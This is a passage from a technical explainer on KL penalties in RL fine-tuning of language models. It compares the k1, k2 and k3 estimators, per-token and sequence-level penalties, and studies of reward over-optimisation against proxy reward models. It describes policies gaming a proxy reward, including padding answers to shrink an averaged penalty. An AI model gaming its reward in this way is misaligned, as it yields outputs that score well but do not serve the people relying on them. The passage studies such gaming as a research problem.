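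Long responses also make the sequence-level penalty noisy. If the log-ratios of 1,000 tokens vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, their sum has a standard deviation of about 3.2. A sequence-level penalty multiplies the first token's gradient by that sum, while a per-token penalty multiplies it by a single log-ratio. The per-token penalty is therefore biased but much less noisy.

### What each estimator does as a loss

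Training code can include a KL estimate in the loss and compute its gradient by automatic differentiation. This holds the sampled tokens fixed, so the gradient leaves out how changing the policy changes the probability of drawing those tokens. As a result, it can be a biased estimate of the true KL gradient even when the KL estimate itself is unbiased.

| Estimator, applied to one token | Its derivative | Average at a given prefix |
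|---|---|---|
| k1 | g | Zero |
| k2 | ρ·g | Gradient of KL(π_θ‖π_ref) |
| k3 | (1 − π_ref/π_θ)·g | Gradient of KL(π_ref‖π_θ) |

The derivative of k1 doesn't involve the reference policy, so including k1 in the loss adds only noise to the gradient. Although k2 is a biased estimate of the KL value, it gives the correct per-token gradient of reverse KL.

For k3, the average of g is zero, which leaves −(π_ref/π_θ)·g. Averaging this over the policy's samples cancels π_θ and gives −Σ_v π_ref(v)·∇log π_θ(v), the gradient of forward KL. This gradient comes entirely from the control variate, π_ref/π_θ − 1. Tang and Munos point out that multiplying the control variate by λ leaves the estimate unbiased but multiplies the gradient by λ, so at λ = 0 there is no regularisation.

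k3 in the loss does not minimise the forward KL between whole responses either. That quantity averages over prefixes from the reference policy, while training visits prefixes from the policy. If the policy picked B 90% of the time, the divergence after B would have a weight of 0.9 instead of the reference policy's 0.5.

Tang and Munos checked the single-choice case with 100 options and four samples per update. When they minimised divergence alone, it rose with k1 in the loss as the parameters drifted at random, and fell more slowly with k3 in the loss than with the correct gradient. With a reward added, k3 led to the policy that is optimal under a forward-KL penalty, π(y) = β·π_ref(y)/(c − r(y)), where the constant c makes the probabilities add up to one. In the two-token model with β = 0.5, this formula gives C a probability of 0.81 after B, compared with 0.88 under reverse KL. Applying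 it again to the first token, with 0.81 as the expected reward for B, gives B a probability of 0.78. In this model, k3 in the loss keeps the policy closer to the reference than either form of the reverse-KL penalty.

Liu and colleagues emphasise the opposite case, in which k3 is too weak. They compare the multipliers of g, which are ρ for k2 and 1 − π_ref/π_θ for k3. If the policy makes a token 1,000 times more probable than the reference policy does, the multiplier is 6.9 with k2 and just under 1 with k3. If it makes the token ten times less probable, the multiplier is −2.3 with k2 and −9 with k3.

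Both accounts are right, because most of k3's gradient comes from rare tokens. After B, when C has probability 0.9, the average gradient on the log odds of C is 0.198 for k2 and 0.400 for k3, and D contributes 0.36 of the 0.400. About 35% of batches with ten samples after B contain no D. In those batches, k3's gradient is 0.044, smaller than k2's 0.059.

### The same estimators in the reward

When the KL penalty is part of the reward, the code treats the KL estimate as a constant and subtracts it from the score. Training then multiplies g_n by the sum of the estimates from token n onwards. For k1, this gives exactly the sequence-level gradient derived above.

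Liu and colleagues prove that k1 in the reward and k2 in the loss have the same average gradient, but their proof treats the whole response as one action. In that case k2 is (ρ_1 + … + ρ_T)²/2, and its derivative contains products between every pair of positions, as the sequence-level gradient requires. Training code usually applies k2 to each token separately, which gives (ρ_1² + … + ρ_T²)/2, and the derivative then contains only the products of each position with itself. In the two-token model with B at 0.5, the gradient on the first token is 0.092 when k2 is applied to whole responses and zero when it is applied to separate tokens.

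Moving k2 or k3 from the loss to the reward can reverse the direction of the penalty. The following figures are average gradients on the log odds of C after B, when C has probability 0.9. A positive figure means training moves that probability back towards the reference value of 0.5.

| | In the loss | In the reward |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0 | 0.198 |
| k2 | 0.198 | −0.101 |
| k3 | 0.400 | −0.202 |

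k3 equals 2.39 when the policy picks D and 0.14 when it picks C. Deducting these amounts from the reward teaches the policy to avoid D, which takes it further from the reference policy. At its own position, k3 in the reward gives the reverse-KL gradient minus the forward-KL gradient, here 0.198 − 0.400. Its effect on earlier tokens is correct on average, because there only its unbiased value matters.

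Shah and colleagues measured these errors on their model of zeros and ones, where they could calculate the true sequence-level gradient. Over 200 trials of 1,000 strings each, only k1 in the reward gave an unbiased gradient, and k3 in the reward had the largest bias. They also note that placing an estimator in both the reward and the loss recovers the correct gradient. For k3 after B, the two contributions are −0.202 and 0.400, which sum to the required 0.198.

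Zhang and Ba get the same correction at a single position by multiplying k3 by π_θ divided by a frozen copy of itself. This ratio equals 1, so the estimate's value doesn't change, but differentiating the ratio supplies the missing term. The derivative simplifies to ρ·g for every sample, as it does for k2, and the penalty is still per-token.

When the code normalises rewards, the effect of β also depends on whether the penalty is applied before or after normalisation. According to Liu and colleagues, PPO-style code subtracts the penalty before normalising, which rescales reward and penalty together. GRPO normalises the reward alone, dividing it by the standard deviation within the group of responses, and adds the penalty afterwards. Relative to the original reward, the penalty's coefficient is therefore β times that standard deviation. With eight responses and rewards of 0 or 1, the coefficient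 is 0.5β if four are correct and about 0.33β if only one is. If all eight get the same score, the reward has no effect and only the penalty acts on the policy.

### Responses from an older policy

The averages above assume that the current policy, π_θ, generated the responses. When GRPO or PPO reuses responses from an older policy, π_old, it must reweight each token by w = π_θ/π_old. Zhang and colleagues show that GRPO applies this weight to its reward term but not to its KL term, so the gradient does not match the intended objective.

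Suppose the samples come from an older policy that picked C 80% of the time after B, while the current policy picks it 90% of the time. D then appears in 20% of the samples instead of 10%, and without the weight, k3's average gradient is 0.756 instead of 0.400. Weighting C by 0.9/0.8 = 1.125 and D by 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 restores the correct average.

Two implementations of an importance-weighted k3 loss can penalise different divergences, depending on whether they differentiate the weight w. Zhang and Ba treat w as a constant, which keeps k3's forward-KL gradient of 0.400. Zhang and colleagues differentiate the product of w and k3, so each sample's derivative becomes w·ρ·g and the average is the reverse-KL gradient of 0.198.

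When the KL penalty is part of the reward, PPO's importance weights apply to it automatically, as Liu and colleagues point out. PPO's clipping also applies to it, so when the clip stops a token's update because its probability has moved too far from π_old, the penalty on that token has no effect either. A KL penalty added as a separate loss term keeps acting on such tokens unless the code clips it as well.

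As with the estimates of KL itself, these token-level weights leave the frequency of the prefixes uncorrected.

### Dividing by length

GRPO divides both the reward and KL terms of each response's loss by the number of tokens in the response. A token's divergence therefore has a weight of β/10 in a 10-token response and β/1,000 in a 1,000-token response. Because the reward term shrinks by the same factor, the balance between reward and penalty within a response stays the same, but each token of a long response has less influence on the update.

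Other code divides by the total number of tokens in the batch, which gives every token the same weight. If a batch has two answers, of 10 and 190 tokens, the longer one gets 95% of the total weight, compared with half under GRPO's method. If the code divides the penalty by the answer's length but not the reward term, the effective β falls as answers get longer.

Length matters even more when the penalty is part of the reward. With a steady divergence of 0.01 nats per token and β = 0.05, the summed penalty averages 0.1 for a 200-token answer and 1.0 for a 2,000-token answer, enough to cancel a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Using the mean log-ratio instead of the sum keeps the average penalty at 0.0005, whatever the answer's length.

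Averaging the penalty over tokens also lets the policy reduce it by padding the answer. If a 100-token answer gains 100 tokens to which the policy and the reference model assign the same probabilities, its mean log-ratio halves while the total stays the same. When the mean is subtracted from the reward, the smaller deduction gives the padded answer a higher return, so training favours it. GRPO's penalty does not itself create this incentive, because it is part of the loss, where the code treats the length as a constant.

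## Which form of the penalty trains better models?

Researchers disagree about whether sequence-level or per-token penalties train better models. Shah and colleagues found that k1 in the reward, a sequence-level penalty, trains better mathematics models than k3 in the loss, the per-token penalty used in GRPO. Zhang and Ba recommend per-token penalties for long reasoning and report large gains from a method that uses one. Both studies changed something else along with the level of the penalty, so their findings conflict less than they seem to.

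Most of the experiments use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program rather than a learned reward model checks each answer, usually against a known solution.

### Estimators that fail in practice

Shah and colleagues trained two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a dataset of competition mathematics. For each problem, they sampled five answers of up to 1,024 tokens from the current policy. They tried k1 and k3 in both the reward and the loss, with β set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.

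With k3 in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely at every β in both models. This fits the earlier calculation, in which k3 in the reward pushed the policy away from the reference at the token's own position.

k1 in the loss adds only noise to the gradient, so it should act like no penalty at all. Llama trained stably with it only at β = 0.1. Qwen was stable at 0.05 and unstable at 1, while the paper's text and a figure caption conflict on the values in between. In the stable runs, accuracy was similar to that of a run with no penalty. Shah and colleagues suggest that the noise caused the instability. That is plausible, but the noise grows in proportion to β, and Llama was unstable at 0.05 and stable at 0.1, so chance differences between runs probably mattered too. Liu and colleagues saw no such instability when they put k1 in the loss for a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B,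 at β = 0.5. Its training curves were almost the same as those without a penalty.

The choice of estimator matters even more when the estimator is applied to whole responses. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (Ou, Han and colleagues, 2025) studied diffusion language models, which start from a fully masked response and fill in tokens over several steps, not necessarily from left to right. The probability of a token given the tokens before it is hard to compute in these models, so Ou and colleagues estimated a lower bound on the log-probability of the whole response. They used the difference between the policy's bound and the reference model's bound as the log-ratio.

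They then trained a model to solve Sudoku puzzles with each of the three estimators. With k2, the model learned steadily and reached the highest final reward. With k1, the reward rose at first, then fluctuated violently and fell to zero partway through training. With k3, the reward stayed low throughout. Ou and colleagues attribute the failure of k3 to the exponential in its formula, which can become enormous on whole responses.

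The Sudoku test is another reason to avoid k3 on whole responses. It doesn't show that sequence-level penalties are better than per-token ones, because all three estimators worked on whole responses. Ou and colleagues also report that "sequence-level" training beat "token-level" training on Sudoku, but those terms describe how the algorithm weights the reward update, not the form of the penalty.

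### k1 in the reward against k3 in the loss

The other two combinations Shah and colleagues tried, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss, trained stably. They compared the resulting models on two sets of mathematics problems ("in-domain") and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions ("out-of-domain"). The scores are averages over 32 sampled answers per question and three seeds.

k1 in the reward did better on every test. For Qwen at β = 0.05, its average relative gain over k3 in the loss was 6.21% in-domain and 19.06% out-of-domain. For Llama, the gains were 15.94% in-domain and 3.65% out-of-domain. These are relative figures, so a gain of 19% would take a score of 40% to about 48%. Shah and colleagues emphasise the benefit outside the training subject, but only Qwen gained more there.

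They attribute the advantage to the unbiased gradient of k1 in the reward. They tested this by putting each estimator in both the reward and the loss, which removes the bias for k3 too. After 150 steps of training Qwen at β = 0.1, k3 in the loss alone did worse than k1 in the reward, k1 in both places and k3 in both places. k1 in the reward was best on mathematics, and k3 in both places was best on the science questions. k3 can therefore work well once the code supplies the missing part of its gradient.

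This still leaves two possible causes, because k3 in the loss differs from k1 in the reward in both the level of the penalty (per-token or sequence-level) and the direction of the divergence.

| | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence-level gradient | k1 in the reward | Needs responses sampled from the reference policy |
| Per-token gradient | k2 in the loss | k3 in the loss |

Comparing k1 in the reward with k2 in the loss would show the effect of applying the penalty at the sequence level rather than per token, and comparing k2 with k3 in the loss would show the effect of the KL divergence's direction. Shah and colleagues left out k2 because it is a biased estimate of the KL value and less common in practice.

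The comparison also uses the same β for both forms, which doesn't guarantee the same restraint on the policy. Accuracy fell as β rose for both forms, and training with no penalty did best in a further test, where Qwen3-4B-Instruct had to predict a program's output from its input or its input from its output. One form could therefore score higher simply because it restrains the policy less at the same β. Both forms did best at β = 0.05, the lowest value in the main sweep, so k3 in the loss might have caught up at a lower value.

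Measurements on the trained Qwen models give some support to this possibility. The policy stayed closer to the reference policy, as measured by forward KL, when k3 was in the loss. Its entropy was lower when k1 was in the reward. Shah and colleagues say that neither measurement directly explains the difference in accuracy.

### Training on responses from older policies

Large training runs often generate responses and update the policy at the same time, so the responses come from versions of the policy that are several updates old. Shah and colleagues simulated this with Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. They allowed responses of up to 4,096 tokens, set β to 0.005 and used delays of 5, 10 and 20.

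Training was unstable with no penalty, with k1 in the loss, or with k3 in the reward. It was stable with either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss. The same pattern appeared with Qwen2.5-7B trained on MATH with a delay of 10, and k1 in the reward again scored higher than k3 in the loss on every test.

k1 in the reward also did better in a second training set-up, which strengthens the case for using it. But none of the four combinations gives an unbiased sequence-level gradient when the responses come from an older policy, so an unbiased gradient can't be the whole reason that k1 in the reward does better.

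### Comparing penalties at the same divergence

Tang and Munos plotted training reward against sequence KL, so they did not need to match β across penalties. The better penalty reaches a given reward at a lower divergence. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on the MATH training problems and compared a correct reverse-KL gradient to k3 in the loss. At β = 0.001, the two gave similar curves. With k1 in the loss, the model got the least reward for a given divergence, whatever the value of β.

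Tang and Munos suspect that the two penalties behaved alike because the policy stayed close to the reference, where forward and reverse KL are nearly equal. In the two-token model, if the policy gives C a probability of 0.6 after B and the reference gives it 0.5, reverse KL is 0.0201 nats and forward KL is 0.0204. If the policy's probability rises to 0.9, they are 0.368 and 0.511. Tang and Munos expect that longer training, which moves the policy further from the reference, could make the two penalties behave differently.

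Their curves are compatible with the results of Shah and colleagues, because the curves show reward on the training problems, whereas the largest gain for Qwen was on science questions that were not used in training. But the curves suggest that some of the gap between penalties at equal β would close if the penalties were compared at equal divergence.

Liu and colleagues compared k2 and k3 in the loss by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on about 7,300 mathematics prompts, with responses sampled from the current policy. Both penalties lowered the reward compared with training without one. With k2, the policy's probabilities stayed closer to the reference model's than with k3, rewards and response lengths varied less, and entropy was slightly higher.

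Liu and colleagues interpret this as better regularisation, which is right if the goal is to keep the policy close to the reference, but it isn't evidence that the model is more accurate. They also used a β of 0.5, 500 times the value Tang and Munos used for their curves, so a difference between the two estimators was more likely to show.

### Sequence-level gradients in distillation

The most direct comparison of sequence-level and per-token penalties comes from an experiment with no reward. In on-policy distillation, a smaller model writes responses and training moves its next-token probabilities towards those of a larger model. Tang and Munos used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the reference and an 8-billion-parameter one as the policy, so the divergence was large from the start. They trained the policy only to reduce the sequence KL between the two.

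k3 in the loss made little progress. The correct per-token gradient of reverse KL reduced the divergence steadily, and the sequence-level gradient reduced it faster. Two ways of removing noise from the sequence-level gradient made it faster still. One subtracts the average log-ratio of the other responses in the batch, and the other drops the log-ratios of earlier tokens.

The better per-token method and the sequence-level methods all minimise reverse KL against the same reference, so they differ mainly in whether they work per token or over the whole sequence. Tang and Munos used only four samples for each gradient estimate, so their results show that the extra noise of a sequence-level gradient need not cancel its benefit. But they measured success by sequence KL, which the sequence-level gradient is designed to reduce. Reinforcement learning trades off divergence from the reference against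 reward, so a method that reduces divergence faster doesn't necessarily produce a better policy.

### The case for per-token penalties in long reasoning

Zhang and Ba argue that sequence-level penalties don't help when responses are long and the reward is reliable. Under such a penalty, later tokens count against each choice, and in a reasoning model these can be thousands of tokens of intermediate working. Zhang and Ba accept that the sequence-level gradient is correct for the usual objective, but still recommend a per-token penalty in the loss.

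Their method, EMA Policy Gradient, keeps GRPO's per-token penalty and changes two other things, the reference policy and the estimator.

#### A reference that moves

The reference policy becomes an exponential moving average (EMA) of the policy being trained. At each update of the reference, its parameters change according to

θ_ema ← η·θ_ema + (1 − η)·θ,

where θ are the current policy's parameters and η is a number just below 1. Zhang and Ba recommend η = 0.99, with an update every ten training iterations. The reference then moves slowly. After 500 iterations, or 50 updates, the starting parameters still have a weight of 0.99^50, or about 0.61, in the average.

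A moving reference limits how fast the policy changes, but not how far it goes. Zhang and Ba show this by treating the KL divergence as quadratic for small changes and the reference as updating at every step. Take a single direction in parameter space, with a steady reward gradient g, a learning rate α and a curvature λ, which measures how quickly KL grows along that direction. The gap between the policy and the reference settles at

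αg / ((1 − η) + αβλ).

Suppose αg = 1 and αβλ = 0.01. With a fixed reference (η = 1), the policy moves 100 units from it and stops. With η = 0.99, the gap settles at 50 units, and the policy and reference both keep moving at half a unit per step, half the speed of a policy with no penalty.

This suits tasks with a reliable checker, because the policy can keep improving as long as the reward does. With a learned reward model, the policy could drift slowly but without limit from the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

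#### An estimator that uses more of the vocabulary

The second change replaces k3 with the top-k estimate. The estimate's value is unbiased, but differentiating it directly adds an unwanted term, the gradient of the total probability of the k most probable tokens. Zhang and Ba remove this term by subtracting a correction that is always zero but has the same gradient.

In the two-token model, when C has probability 0.9 after B and k = 1, the correct gradient on the log odds of C is 0.198. Without the correction it is 0.288, because the extra term adds 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The uncorrected estimate therefore moves probability away from the most likely tokens more strongly than the KL penalty should. Zhang and Ba point out that this can help keep the policy's choices varied, and they tested versions that deliberately include the term.

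They also derived a top-k estimate of forward KL, which takes the k tokens that are most probable under the reference policy.

#### What the results separate

Zhang and Ba trained Qwen2.5-3B to answer questions using a search engine and tested it on seven question-answering datasets. They set β to 0.001 and used k = 32 in the top-k runs.

| Training method | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9% |
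| WARP (sequence-level penalty, moving reference) | 10.6% |
| GRPO (per-token k3 in the loss, fixed reference) | 31.2% |
| GRPO with a moving reference | 34.8% |
| Moving reference, top-k reverse KL | 36.4% |
| Moving reference, top-k reverse KL, extra term included | 42.5% |
| Moving reference, top-k forward KL | 42.3% |

The headline 35.6% improvement over GRPO is the relative gain from 31.2% to 42.3%. It includes the effects of both the moving reference and the top-k estimate. Both GRPO and the new method use per-token penalties, so none of the improvement comes from the choice between sequence-level and per-token penalties.

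Zhang and Ba conclude that a per-token penalty is crucial because WARP scored only 10.6%, compared with 34.8% for GRPO with a moving reference. But WARP (Weight Averaged Rewarded Policies) is a separate training method based on averaging the weights of trained models, so the comparison changes much more than the level of the penalty. WARP's score, which is not far above the untrained model's, could equally mean that some other part of the method suits this task badly. Isolating the effect of the level would require two GRPO runs with the same reference and the same direction of KL, one of which also penalised each token for the log-ratios of later tokens. Zhang and Ba report no such comparison.

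In a parallel experiment on mathematics, a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averaged 43.0% on six benchmarks before training, 50.3% after GRPO and 52.8% after EMA Policy Gradient. Both trained versions again used per-token penalties, so this experiment can't show which form is better either.

The table is more informative about noise and direction. k3 in the loss and the top-k forward estimate have the same average gradient at a given prefix, but the score rose from 34.8% to 42.3% when Zhang and Ba replaced k3 with the top-k forward estimate. They attribute the gain to lower noise and the richer signal from comparing many tokens at each position. The top-k forward run also used half the learning rate, which could explain part of the gain. A simpler version that left out the sampled token and kept only the top 32 terms scored 42.2%.

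Forward KL also did better than reverse KL, at 42.3% against 36.4%, but not when reverse KL included the extra term. Without that term, the top-k reverse estimate has an unbiased per-token gradient of reverse KL, yet it did worse than both forward KL and the deliberately altered reverse version. This is evidence against a general rule that the best penalty is the one whose gradient is closest to that of the reverse-KL objective.

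### Why the recommendations differ

Shah and colleagues improved on GRPO's k3 penalty in the loss by moving the penalty to the reward and using a sequence-level reverse-KL gradient. Zhang and Ba also improved on it, but they kept the per-token forward-KL gradient, made it less noisy and let the reference model change during training. Each result shows a weakness of k3 in the loss, but the two methods were never run on the same task, so the results don't show which is better.

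With a fixed reference policy, divergence can build up throughout training, and the log-ratios of later tokens, which a sequence-level penalty includes, can become large. A moving reference keeps the divergence smaller, so sequence-level and per-token penalties should behave more alike on average for responses of a given length. This is another reason to doubt that the level of the penalty alone explains WARP's low score.

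Longer responses favour Zhang and Ba's recommendation, because a sequence-level penalty gets noisier as responses grow. If the per-token log-ratios are independent, the standard deviation of their sum is about four times as large for a 16,000-token response as for a 1,000-token one. A sequence-level penalty could therefore be the better choice for the MATH answers in Shah and colleagues' main comparison, which had at most 1,024 tokens, but the worse one for much longer reasoning. Their Countdown runs show that training with k1 in the reward can still be stable with a 4,096-token limit and a small β.

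The type of reward limits all of these results, because accuracy in RLVR doesn't measure over-optimisation of a learned reward. When a program checks a mathematics answer against the known solution, the reward is close to what people want, so moving away from the reference does little harm as long as more answers are correct. Such tests tend to favour penalties that interfere less with learning. With a learned reward model, a penalty that looks too restrictive on MATH might be more useful. Testing this would require training with sequence-level and per-token penalties against the same learned reward model and comparing the policies' gold rewards at equal divergence.

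## Does the KL penalty prevent reward over-optimisation?

The KL penalty can stop a policy from drifting far enough to over-optimise the reward. But in the main experiment on this question, it worked no better than stopping an unpenalised run at the same KL divergence. Later work got better results by combining a small penalty with information about where the reward model might be wrong.

### A reward model in place of people

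To observe over-optimisation, researchers have to track the gold reward throughout a run, and paying people to judge that many responses is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced people with a gold reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT. It scored pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the response with the higher score always counted as preferred. Gao and colleagues generated 100,000 synthetic comparisons this way, set aside 10% for validation, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest.

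They then used PPO or best-of-n sampling to optimise a policy against each proxy. The policy was usually a fine-tuned GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters. They set β to zero in all but one group of PPO runs. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n responses to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest proxy reward, without changing the model's weights. Gao and colleagues shifted all rewards so that the starting policy averaged zero.

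One prompt in the experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 responses, a 12-million-parameter proxy scored "A sponge" highest, with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. Out of 100, it scored a sentence about a tornado highest, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it scored a description of a pothole highest, and the gold reward was 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The gold model is therefore flawed too, and the experiment measures over-optimisation relative to that model, not to people's judgements.

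### How far best-of-n moves the policy

The responses that best-of-n sampling returns have their own distribution, which diverges from the reference policy as n grows. Gao and colleagues calculated the divergence with a standard formula,

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

To derive it, let u be the fraction of the reference policy's responses that score below a given response. For a single response sampled from the reference policy, u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The highest of n values is below u only if all n are, which has probability u^n, so the best response has density n·u^(n−1), compared with 1 for a single response. The log of this ratio is log n + (n − 1)·log u. Since log u averages −1/n over best-of-n samples, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

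The divergence is 1.4 nats at n = 10, 5.9 at n = 1,000 and 10.0 at n = 60,000. It grows slowly because each further nat requires nearly three times as many samples.

The derivation assumes that no two of the n responses are the same. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is in general only an upper bound on the KL. In their simplest example, a model has two equally likely responses, one better than the other. Best-of-n sampling soon returns the better one almost every time, so the true KL never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 3.6 nats at n = 100 and keeps growing with n.

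Beirami and colleagues also showed that the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the reference policy's most likely response. The formula is therefore nearly exact when n²δ is far below 1. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends the upper bound to a wider class of models, including some with continuous outputs.

Long responses easily meet the condition. A 100-token response whose tokens each have a probability of 0.5 has a total probability of about 10^−30. A short response such as "A sponge" could easily appear many times among 10,000 samples, and the formula would then overstate the KL divergence. Some of Gao and colleagues' best-of-n results at large n may therefore have a lower KL divergence than the formula gives, but their PPO results don't depend on the formula.

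### Two curves and their peaks

As optimisation continued, the proxy reward kept rising while the gold reward rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues described the gold reward R as a function of d = √KL:

best-of-n: R = d·(a − b·d)

PPO: R = d·(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b are fitted separately for each method, and b is unrelated to the penalty coefficient β. A larger a means a faster initial gain, and a larger b means an earlier and lower peak.

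Gao and colleagues chose these curves for their fit to the data rather than deriving them from theory. They settled on the best-of-n curve using results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The PPO curve is infinitely steep at d = 0, so they do not expect it to hold very close to the starting policy.

The gold reward peaks where its derivative is zero. For best-of-n, a − 2b·d = 0, so the peak is at d = a/(2b) and its height is a²/(4b). (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives a/(2b) as the maximum score.) For PPO, a − b·log d − b = 0, so the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1), where the gold reward is b·d.

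Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.2 for best-of-n, and a = 0.6 and b = 0.2 for PPO. These are illustrative values, not fitted ones. Best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5, a divergence of 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples. PPO peaks at d = e² = 7.39, a divergence of 54.6 nats.

| KL (nats) | 1 | 6.25 | 25 | 54.6 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold reward, best-of-n | 0.80 | 1.25 | 0 | | |
| Gold reward, PPO | 0.60 | 1.04 | 1.39 | 1.48 | 1.39 |

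With larger proxies, the gold reward began to fall at a higher KL. For PPO, Gao and colleagues could use the same a for every proxy size, while b fell as the proxy grew. Small changes in b move the peak a long way. In the example, lowering b from 0.2 to 0.18 moves PPO's peak from 55 to 106 nats and raises the gold reward there from 1.48 to 1.86. Training the proxy on more comparisons also improved the gold reward, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. The gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters.

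Random error in the proxy can't by itself explain the decline in gold reward. If the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing high-scoring responses selects partly for noise, so the gold reward still rises, but more slowly than the proxy reward. If the gold reward and the noise have equal variances, the gold reward rises by half a unit for each extra unit of proxy reward. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to responses unlike the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the proxy scores longer answers higher even beyond the point where extra length helps.

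The same divergence between scores appears with human preference data. Lambert's RLHF book, in the chapter *Over Optimization*, describes an experiment in which Bai and colleagues split their preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then optimised a policy against one of the reward models. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains in that model's score no longer carried over to the other model's score.

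### The penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues tested the KL penalty with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. They used a sequence-level penalty in the reward, as in InstructGPT, and repeated the PPO run with several values of β.

Gao and colleagues found that, at a given KL divergence, runs with a penalty reached a higher proxy reward than runs without one. The gold reward was the same, as far as they could measure, whatever the value of the penalty coefficient β. A larger β made the divergence level off sooner, and the gold reward levelled off with it. They concluded that the penalty's effect on the gold reward was "akin to early stopping".

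Theory predicts the higher proxy reward, because π* has the highest expected proxy reward of any policy at the same KL divergence. If a fixed share of the extra proxy reward had reflected real quality, the gold reward would have risen too. It did not measurably rise, so the gap between the two rewards was wider with the penalty than without it. Gao and colleagues therefore set β to zero in their other PPO runs.

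On the illustrative PPO curve, a β that holds the policy at 25 nats gives a gold reward of 1.39, and one that holds it at 55 nats gives the maximum of 1.48. An unpenalised run that continues to 400 nats ends with a gold reward near zero, but a checkpoint saved from that run at 55 nats would also have a gold reward of 1.48.

A well-chosen β therefore prevents the decline in gold reward but doesn't raise its peak. Developers can't locate the peak from the proxy reward, so they need some measure of gold reward to choose β, as they would to choose a stopping point. Checkpoints from a single run cover a range of divergences for early stopping, whereas each new β requires another run. With the penalty, however, the policy can settle near the divergence that β allows, so nobody has to watch for the right moment to stop.

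Gao and colleagues warn that this result "could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters". They mostly used default PPO settings and reported the test in a single environment. PPO also indirectly slows the policy's drift from its starting point by limiting the size of each update. They could not explain why this limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty. The result is good evidence against assuming that a penalty improves the gold reward at a given KL, but it does not prove that a penalty never does.

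### What a comparison at equal KL can show

Lambert claims the opposite in the same chapter, writing that "a higher KL penalty will reduce over-optimization at a given KL distance", though training may take more steps to reach that distance. He cites no experiment for this. Gao and colleagues' penalised runs did drift more slowly, which fits the part about extra steps. But at a given KL, the penalty left gold reward unchanged and widened the gap between proxy and gold reward, which doesn't fit his main claim.

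The evidence better supports the weaker claim that a stronger penalty reduces over-optimisation by keeping the KL lower. That is enough to make the penalty useful. It is also compatible with Lambert's view, in his course lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, that the penalty is the main tool against over-optimisation in practice.

Comparing runs at equal KL is fair only when they use the same optimisation method. PPO used far more KL than best-of-n, about ten times as much by Lambert's estimate, both to improve the gold reward and to over-optimise. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can change in ways that increase KL without affecting either reward. Suppose the reference policy starts 1% of its answers with "Certainly", and training raises this to 100% but otherwise leaves the policy unchanged. This adds ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats of KL, as much as best-of-n sampling with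 n of about 270, even if the word affects neither reward. A small, targeted change can also alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL.

When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, PPO and best-of-n looked much more alike. PPO had a wider gap between proxy and gold reward at first, but its gold reward peaked higher.

### Ensembles show which scores to doubt

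An ensemble of reward models adds information that the KL penalty lacks, because disagreement between the models suggests that a score is unreliable.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five proxy reward models on the same data with different random seeds and compared three ways of combining their scores. Mean optimisation uses the average, worst-case optimisation uses the lowest score, and uncertainty-weighted optimisation uses the average minus λ times the variance, where λ sets the penalty for disagreement.

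Suppose all five models give one response a score of 1, while four give another response a score of 3 and the fifth gives it −2. The first response scores 1 under all three methods. The second has a mean of 2 and a lowest score of −2, and its variance of 4 gives it an uncertainty-weighted score of 0 when λ = 0.5. Mean optimisation therefore favours the second response, while the other two methods favour the first.

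Coste and colleagues built an open version of Gao and colleagues' experiment, with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model trained on human preferences. They also ran versions in which 25% of the proxies' training labels were wrong, to imitate disagreement between human labellers.

With best-of-n sampling, worst-case and uncertainty-weighted optimisation showed no over-optimisation up to n = 12,500, while mean optimisation still over-optimised when labels were noisy. With PPO and no KL penalty, worst-case and uncertainty-weighted optimisation reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.01 eliminated it without notably reducing gold reward. With noisy labels and a single reward model, eliminating over-optimisation required β = 0.2, and the final gold reward was significantly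 lower.

The earlier example with responses A, B and C, where only B had any gold reward, shows how an ensemble can make a weak penalty sufficient. If disagreement in the ensemble lowers C's score from 2 to 0.5, the expected gold reward rises from 0.38 to 0.52 at β = 1, and from 0.05 to 0.92 at β = 0.25. With C's score less misleading, the stronger penalty (β = 1) mainly keeps the policy from choosing B more often.

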